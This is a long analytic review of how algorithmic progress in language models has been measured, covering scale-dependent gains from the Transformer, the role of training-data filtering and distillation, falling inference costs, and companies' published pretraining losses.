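
The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a log scale. The total corresponds to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8× in the study by Ho and colleagues. The remaining 6.5× gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small inventions that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

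The gains are much smaller for small models. The measured improvements come to 7.9× at the scale of the ablations, or about 76× after adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, data and tokens. Gundlach and colleagues say that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer keeps training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer on ever larger budgets. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, with the mixture-of-experts gain fixed at 2×. Both figures are correct, but the 63% growth comes from the larger budgets rather than from any new invention by the developer.

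Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, used an earlier version of the results in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) to estimate algorithmic progress without growth in compute. In that version, the gain from algorithms between 2017 and 2025 was about 21,400× as training runs grew, but only 155× at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute constant would therefore have removed about half of the progress on a log scale. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from the Transformer, so progress after its adoption would have been far slower.

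### How far the curves can be trusted

In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho mainly objects that the argument extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Ho was discussing an earlier version, but the current one extrapolates across almost the same distance, from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A gap that widens steadily among small models could stop widening among large ones.

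The estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve much further than the Transformer curve. If a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is more than a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need over 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷. Even the 29× figure appears to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need several times 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the stricter target.

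Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. An earlier abstract of the paper gave a total of 6,930× for the same period, about twice the current figure. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports that the two changes accounted for 91% of the total in the first version, at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

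Tuning could also bias the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. To give the LSTM a fair chance, they used one layer, because two did worse, and switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Switching off dropout lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might still improve the LSTM's slope. Exponents also vary between experiments. DeepMind's 2022 study found 0.154 for Transformers, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. That differs from 0.093 by more than the Transformer's exponent differs from the LSTM's here.

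The treatment of mixture-of-experts probably makes the scale-dependent share too low. Forethought cites two studies that found the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰. A comment on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* uses another study to suggest 3× to 6×, depending on the fraction of experts the model uses at a time. The comment adds that these models need more text per active parameter, so comparisons that give both designs the same amount of text understate the benefit. If the gain is 7× and depends on scale, the total in the table rises to about 12,000×, and scale-dependent changes make up 97% of it.

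A total closer to 22,000× would not by itself confirm the account because, if Whitfill is right about selection bias, 22,000× may be much too high. The best-supported finding is that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs over the range the experiments covered. The size of the resulting gain in modern training runs is much less certain.

Ho also notes that the study leaves out post-training and relies on other papers for the effect of data. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Post-training methods may depend on scale too. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning works poorly in small models because they rarely produce successful answers for training to reward. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which changes to reinforcement learning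 altered the slope of the training curve. But nobody has published a curve for these methods like the one for Transformers and LSTMs.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested other components in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They call advances whose benefit depends on scale "compute-dependent" and those that help about equally at every scale "compute-independent".

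They first estimated gains from published results. For the Transformer, they compared how much compute different designs needed to reach similar translation scores, and estimated a gain of 20–50×. They classed it as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts (7–11×) and sparse attention (4.8–7×), in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent advances were smaller, at about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. Some of these comparisons are loose. For example, the 11× figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in much more than their use of experts.

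The researchers then trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding components to a plain baseline. They compared how many training steps each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Component added | Gain in the 50-million-parameter model | Gain in the 110-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
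| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some calculations, made the smaller model less efficient but did little harm in the larger one. A laboratory that tested them only on the smaller model would probably have rejected them. This difference fits the researchers' definition of a compute-dependent advance, although neither component produced a gain at either size.

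The other half of the table fits the definitions less well. The combined gain from the three "compute-independent" components fell by almost half, from 3.48× to 1.80×, when the model roughly doubled in size. If the decline continued, these components would help little in a large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for full training. The results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model (3.42 against 3.54), which should mean a gain above 1× by the paper's definition.

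In the smaller model, the three components together gave 3.48×, close to the 3.65× predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues found a large shortfall when they compared combined changes with single ones. The results may differ because Sanderson's team added parts to an old design, while Gundlach's team mostly removed parts from a modern one, where a missing part does more damage.

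These experiments also show that counting FLOP can miss large gains in speed. FlashAttention moves data around the chip more efficiently without reducing the calculation, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 1×. Yet it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. When first introduced, multi-query attention saved almost nothing in training but made generating text about 12 times faster.

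Josephson (2025), a member of the Chicago team, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That figure probably depends on the unit used to measure the gain. Multiplying the team's published estimates and taking logarithms gives a share of 86–89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found by a different method.

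Josephson concluded that access to large-scale compute gives a laboratory an advantage in discovering methods as well as in using them. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many gains that depend on compute. Both may be right. The experiments probably need to be large enough to show a difference in slope, which takes far less compute than a final training run but far more than these two academic teams could afford.

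### What remains for the core algorithm

Byrnes uses results from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate a gain of less than 10× from improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five other changes combined that their paper covers, and another 2× for methods the paper doesn't cover, such as the Muon optimiser. Multiplied together, these come to about 9×, or roughly 30% a year. The estimate also excludes methods for handling long documents, which Byrnes considers important but could not quantify.

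This is much less than the several-fold a year that statistical studies report, but the two can be reconciled. Ho points out that at 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their designs don't look different enough to explain that. The rest would have to come from scale-dependent gains, better data and post-training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined old and new model recipes with old and new datasets, and a simple reading of their results suggests that the datasets contributed more.

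Byrnes's estimate is a judgement, and some evidence suggests that it is too low. With a gain of 7× for mixture-of-experts, the same calculation would give about 21×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studied a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, algorithms improved by about 1.6× a year, which would compound to about 43× over eight years. However, the contestants focused on one small target, so their progress may not carry over to other models or last for eight years.

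In the comments on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, readers also disagreed about what the concentration of gains implies for the future. One argued that software would advance slowly without more hardware, because all but two of the improvements had been small. Another argued that if two changes produced 91% of the gain, a third could be just as large. Two examples are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

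### Measuring the gain inside a company

AI companies could measure scale dependence at the frontier directly. In the earlier example from Davidson, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is about 3×. To find the gain without the extra compute, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5×.

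The 3× figure describes what the company achieved. The 2.5× figure is the relevant one for predicting a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research and the improved software makes them better researchers still, with little growth in compute. Many forecasts of such an explosion depend on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

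In these models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Because growth rates are compared on a log scale, replacing 3× (3.3× before rounding) with 2.5× lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

Forecasts are close enough to the threshold for this to matter. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses a more detailed model, found an explosion in 49% of its simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other parameters combined.

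The exponents from Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough check on Davidson's view that the distortion is small in practice. If a year's new methods changed the slope as much as the move from LSTMs to Transformers did, tripling compute over that year would inflate the measured gain by about 50%. If the new methods resembled the later changes to the Transformer, the inflation would be only about 5%. Comparing every four months instead of once a year would reduce the 50% to about 15%, because compute would grow only 1.4-fold between comparisons.

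Davidson wants companies to publish the results of such comparisons. A company would need to train a model with its new methods at the previous year's scale, which in the example takes a third as much compute as its latest training run.

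## How much of the progress came from better training data

The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers trained every model on the same web text, so they could not measure how much developers gained by improving the text. Developers have improved their training data in several ways, which require different resources.

| Improvement | What developers do | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| More digitised text | Collect more web pages, books and code | People who write and publish for their own reasons |
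| Filtering | Remove spam, duplicates and unhelpful pages | Experiments, and often a model that scores pages |
| Expert data | Pay specialists to write questions, answers and worked reasoning | Money and skilled labour |
| Synthetic data | Use a model to write or rewrite training text | Compute and an existing model |
| Distillation | Train a model on a stronger model's outputs | The compute already spent on the stronger model |
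| Practice environments | Build tasks for reinforcement learning, such as a working copy of a shopping website | Programmers and compute |

Apart from the growth in digitised text, statistical studies tend to count gains from these improvements as "algorithmic progress".

### Millidge's argument

AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the label "algorithmic progress" is misleading. Millidge wrote that developers changed their core methods little between 2022 and 2024, and that better data mattered far more than most new algorithms. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning with checkable answers and a stage of training between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on suitable data.

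The essay's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later model Qwen3. Their architectures and training set-ups are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on subjects that nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

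The comparison can't isolate data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger and a bigger dataset takes more compute to train on. Millidge argues from experience and calls the evidence "theoretically just vibes". The proper test proposed in the essay is to train an old and a new model recipe on both an old and a new dataset, with compute held fixed.

Comparisons of released models rarely show how much of an improvement came from better data. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter saw this as a large efficiency gain that did not come from distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from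 books as theirs. Better methods at DeepMind could also explain the result.

### Experiments that change only the data

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) created *DataComp-LM*, a contest for comparing training datasets. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They choose which documents to keep and then train a standard Transformer with a fixed recipe, so any difference in scores comes from the data. The organisers ran 416 experiments, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

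The best filter in DataComp-LM was a simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. The filter kept the 10% of documents that scored highest. For the largest models tested, changing the details of the filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, from 35% to 44%. People's judgements of quality helped little in finding good training text.

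A model trained on the resulting dataset scored 5 percentage points higher than Llama 2 7B on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. Another scored 64%, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, with 6.6 times less compute. Meta trained the Llama models with its own recipes, so these savings don't come from data alone. A stricter comparison in the same paper uses one recipe for two filtered datasets. The model trained on 140 billion tokens of the contest organisers' dataset scored 38.3%, while the model trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%, which implies a compute saving of at least 2×.

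FineWeb-Edu was a large improvement on some other public datasets. To make it, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages for educational value. They trained a smaller classifier to imitate the scores and used it to cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. They then trained identical models of 1.71 billion parameters on different datasets. With 350 billion tokens each, the filter raised MMLU accuracy from 33% to 37%, and accuracy on a set of science questions from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached a score after 38 billion tokens that took 300 billion tokens with another dataset, Matrix.

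Two papers report smaller gains. *FLUX* (2026) describes a filtering method that matched the *DataComp-LM* dataset with 34% less compute. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses a small existing model to select text for particular tasks.

| Comparison | Measured on | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu against Matrix | MMLU | About 8× |
| *DataComp-LM* dataset against FineWeb-Edu | MMLU | At least 2× |
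| *FLUX* against *DataComp-LM* dataset | Combined score | 1.5× |
| Selection for target tasks against other methods | Average of six benchmarks | 1.3–2.4× |

These factors can't simply be multiplied together, because the experiments used different tests and model sizes. They also aren't yearly rates. The eightfold figure, for example, compares datasets from the same period, since Matrix was current when Penedo and colleagues tested it.

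The gains also depend on what the model is for. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code than the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb, but worse at predicting general web pages and social media. This supports Millidge's claim that much of the benefit comes from matching the training text to the tasks that developers measure.

### Recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025

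In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han ran a test close to the one Millidge proposed. They picked one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing losses would not be a fair test of models trained on different text.

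Over the six years, the newest dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× (about 1.5× a year), and the newest recipe gave 3.7× (about 1.24× a year). Together, they gave only about 15× (1.57× a year), compared with the 44× they would have given if the separate gains had multiplied.

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The shortfall in the combined compute saving suggests more overlap than that. Assuming both separate gains are relative to the 2019 model and dataset, the order of counting matters again:

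| Order of counting | Data contributes | Recipe contributes | Data's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average of both orders | 6.9× | 2.2× | 72% |

Data contributes more than the recipe whichever is counted first, as Millidge predicted, though only slightly more when the recipe is. The combined gain of 1.57× a year is well below the 2.8× that Ho and colleagues estimated from published language models. Better selection of web text therefore doesn't explain the faster estimates, at least in models this small.

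The experiment probably undervalues recipes, because many changes to architecture and training are meant to keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, and they bring little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also leaves out the kinds of data that Millidge considers most important now. Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, and Patel and Han did not test expert or synthetic data. They also did not test reinforcement learning, to which they attribute much of the progress of the past two years.

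### Filtering at larger scales

Small models have limited capacity, so junk text harms them more. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with more compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, passing over the text many times. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, because the filters had also removed text that a large model could learn from. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

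The larger the collection of text, the more compute it takes before filtering stops helping. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of up to 10 billion tokens to the full 240 trillion and predicted that unfiltered text would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,000 times less, so filtering should still be useful for some years. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models or post-training.

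If the trend holds, the compute-equivalent gain from filtering shrinks as training runs grow, whereas the gain from the Transformer increases. The savings measured in small models would then overstate what the same filters achieve in frontier models. Li and colleagues found that the best datasets for small models were usually also the best for models of 7 billion parameters, but their advantage over other datasets could still shrink as models grow.

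### The cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes broke down the 600-fold drop in training cost from GPT-2 to nanochat into several factors, the largest of which was 8× for data. Only the 6× for hardware is based on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in chip performance per dollar. The other factors, including the one for data, are guesses. A large factor for data is reasonable, because nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational content, and was compared with GPT-2 on knowledge and reasoning tests from *DataComp-LM*.

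The hardware factor may be too low, and a higher one would leave less of the progress to attribute to other inputs. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Applying that rate to the last three of the seven years raises the hardware factor from 6× to about 9×. Gundlach compared the rental price and speed of Google's 2019 chips with those of an Nvidia chip in 2024 and got about 11×. With 11× for hardware, and Byrnes's guesses of 5× for algorithms and 2.5× for engineering, data would account for only about 4×.

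Gundlach also examined an earlier replication by Andrej Karpathy, the researcher behind nanochat, who in 2024 matched the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach attributed about 10× of the cost reduction to cheaper hardware, about 3× to using fewer FLOP, and a little over 2× to engineering.

Better text explains only part of the 3×. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on many passes over a small dataset, and a model learns less from rereading text than from fresh text. Karpathy used mostly fresh text and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Gundlach suspects that text quality, with dataset size held fixed, contributed about 2–4× over this period, and summarises the lesson as "it is not the data, but how you use it". These figures are rough because OpenAI did not publish how many times it repeated the dataset. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests,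 such as advanced mathematics.

### Running costs and distillation

Better data can also make a model cheaper to use, by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly these running costs fell in *The Price of Progress*. For models on the market between April 2024 and November 2025, they calculated the price of completing a benchmark from the number of tokens each model used and the lowest available price per token. They then fitted:

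log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × log-odds of a correct answer + b₂ × date

Here b₂ is the change in price over time at a fixed score. To separate the effect of technology from that of competition, the analysis uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than the cost. It also divides out the fall in hardware prices. The results below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. "Best-value" models are those that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

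| Models included | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6× | 2.2–9.6× |
| Best-value open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| All open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 0.85×, a slight rise | 0.4–1.7× |

The widely quoted figure of 3× a year therefore applies only to the best-value models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that developers of other models may be aiming for speed or for skills the benchmark doesn't test. The rate also varied with performance. Without the adjustments for hardware and competition, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. But the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

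GovAI treats the 3.2× estimate as the most relevant measure and gives it half the weight in its own figure for efficiency progress. But *The Price of Progress* defines algorithmic progress broadly enough to include better training data and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation is the main explanation. As the largest models improve, developers can distil better small models from them, which reach scores that previously required a bigger model.

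One commenter objected that distillation should bring a single jump, and that once developers distil all their small models, those models should improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied with a hypothetical example in which Alice distils an older Claude model into 100 billion parameters and Bob distils a newer, stronger one into 40 billion. Bob's better teacher can make up for his model's smaller size, so the two models may perform equally well while Bob's costs much less to run. The commenter accepted that this could keep costs falling.

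Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that either distillation or mixture-of-experts designs could explain why prices fell faster among stronger models, but the price data can't confirm that distillation was the cause. Developers publish little about their training data, so outsiders often can't tell which models were trained on another model's outputs. Distillation is unlikely to explain all the gains in training efficiency because, according to Epoch AI, some studies found rapid progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

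If Byrnes is right, cheaper small models are partly a delayed benefit of the compute used to train large ones. If frontier training stopped, running costs could keep falling for a while as developers made fuller use of existing large models to train small ones, but this source of savings would eventually run out.

### Spending on experts and practice environments

AI developers' spending gives some idea of how much they value data they can't get from the web. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. In early 2026, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

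These sums are smaller than the companies' spending on compute. Millidge thought it plausible that data spending was growing about as fast as compute spending, at 3–4× a year, but did not have the figures to show it.

Byrnes argues that companies would not pay so much for expert data unless it improved their best models. Their spending is good evidence that the data helps, but we can infer little from it about how much of past progress came from data. Companies pay for data that they expect to be useful next, whereas most of the text used to train earlier models cost them almost nothing per page. Spending a small amount on data for a skill that models lacked could also produce a large improvement. Patel and Han suggest comparing what companies spend on data, compute and researchers as one way to estimate the value of each.

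### The supply of public text

Whether public text is running out depends on how strictly developers filter it. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that 200–500 trillion tokens of text are available on the internet. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens left after removing adult sites, repetitive pages and most non-English text from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates and applying further filters reduced this to 15 trillion. The best filter in *DataComp-LM* left only 3.8 trillion.

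Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 40 trillion tokens, ten times what the strictest of these filters leaves. Developers often use more text per parameter than that, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. High-quality English web text is therefore already scarce for the largest runs, although the web as a whole still has several times more text than these runs need.

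Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but Mohri and colleagues cite research that found diminishing returns after about four passes. Developers can also loosen their filters, which should hurt results less as models grow, or generate new text from the old. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that synthetic text made this way gave better results than repetition. Producing it took 27% of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19% for one with 1.1 billion.

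These results suggest that a shortage of text would make training more expensive before it stopped progress. But the models were very small, and Patel and Han consider how well synthetic data works for expanding a dataset a crucial open question. If it works poorly, they expect pretraining progress to stall, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by selecting from it.

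### How far data is a separate input

AI research contributed little to the growth of the web or to the books and code that people published there. Most of the later improvements in data depended on compute, research or both.

Filtering can take a lot of compute if a language model reads every page. *DataOrchestra* (2026) estimates the compute for each pass as 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written), where N is the model's parameter count. A filter with 1 billion parameters that read all 240 trillion tokens in the *DataComp-LM* pool would use about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. Developers can reduce this compute with simpler filters and spread it over many models, but studies that count only the final training run leave it out. They also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text. If that makes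 up 19% of total compute, an apparent 2× reduction in training compute is really about 1.6×.

Choosing a filter is also experimental research. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 GPU hours. At the training speed that Li and colleagues report, this would have been enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3 trillion tokens. The experiments overturned some reasonable assumptions, including that removing duplicates across the whole collection would improve it. In one older part of the archive, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% that was removed, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

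Data is even harder to separate from methods in reinforcement learning. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that practice tasks were useless until researchers invented a way for models to learn from them, and that synthetic data from a better algorithm should count as algorithmic progress. Conversely, Millidge argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because earlier training data had made models good enough to complete some tasks, which gave them successes to learn from.

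A limit on AI research would therefore also restrict much of the work on data, though companies could still collect text and pay experts. AI systems that speed up research could also speed up data work. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tests AI agents that choose training examples while the training recipe stays fixed, so they can improve results only through the data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in datasets look like work that automated researchers could do by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results.

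## What AI companies have disclosed about their training runs

Outsiders have usually had to estimate how much compute the leading companies use, and have rarely known the pretraining loss of a commercial model. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for its models since GPT-3.5. In December, Anthropic published losses for its own models and an upper bound on the compute used for most of its recent ones. Google DeepMind had already given a more general account of its progress that October.

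### OpenAI's pretraining losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing safety standards. He acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) defines this as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a passage. By this definition, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

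OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text from its own codebase. In the table, the losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are rounded figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on both companies' data. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

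| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not given |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger. The scores support this, since o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss.

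Pretraining can improve even when the loss curve is flat. If GPT-4o reached GPT-4's loss with less compute, OpenAI's methods or data had improved. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show any such reduction in compute.

### What reasoning models added

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and the models write out their working at length before they answer. Both the training and each answer take extra compute, so the models' advantage comes from both a new method and more compute.

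The matching losses suggest that GPT-4o and o1 started from very similar pretrained models. Epoch AI gives scores for several such pairs on its public index:

| Before reasoning training | After reasoning training | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 128.8 | o1, 142.7 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 |

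The pairs are not controlled experiments, because developers may have made other changes between releases and the ordinary version of Qwen3 also had extensive post-training. Even so, the differences show that a company could gain a great deal or very little from reasoning training, depending on how it applied the method.

Meta's Llama models give a rough way to convert these points into compute. Meta trained the models in each family on similar amounts of text, so training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. In the Llama 2 family, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters added 15.2 points. In Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion added 13.6 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At these rates, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 8 to 54, and the step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was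 equivalent to multiplying it by 3 to 7.

In 2025, Epoch AI judged reasoning models to be as large an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at about 10×. The figure for reasoning depends heavily on the benchmark, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. It would be lower on an index with more tests of general knowledge.

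### The break in the capability trend

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A single invention would normally raise scores once without changing the yearly rate, but the faster rate lasted at least until June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, about 26 points more than o1-mini. One likely reason is that companies had used little compute for reinforcement learning and could increase that amount very quickly. If so, the faster rate depends partly on growth in compute that can't continue once reinforcement learning uses a large part of their compute.

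The timing is less certain than these two rates suggest. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The analysis also cites METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, on which progress sped up by 40% in October 2024. The dates are close enough to make reasoning models a good explanation. But few models set a new record in any given year, so one unusual release can move the estimated date of the speedup by months. To check for this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* prepares the data in four ways. One version keeps only models that beat all earlier ones, and another keeps the main numbered releases from three companies.

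The industry-wide trend also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also about twofold. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year between July 2023 and August 2025, and by about 21 points a year over the following ten months.

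AI assistance with research at Anthropic may explain the later break. METR studied how much this assistance was speeding up research there, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that the effect was already dramatic. But nostalgebraist suggests that the break may simply be due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted a year later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to help from AI, because the systems of the time were not good enough. However, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires that Anthropic substantially increased its reinforcement learning only later that year.

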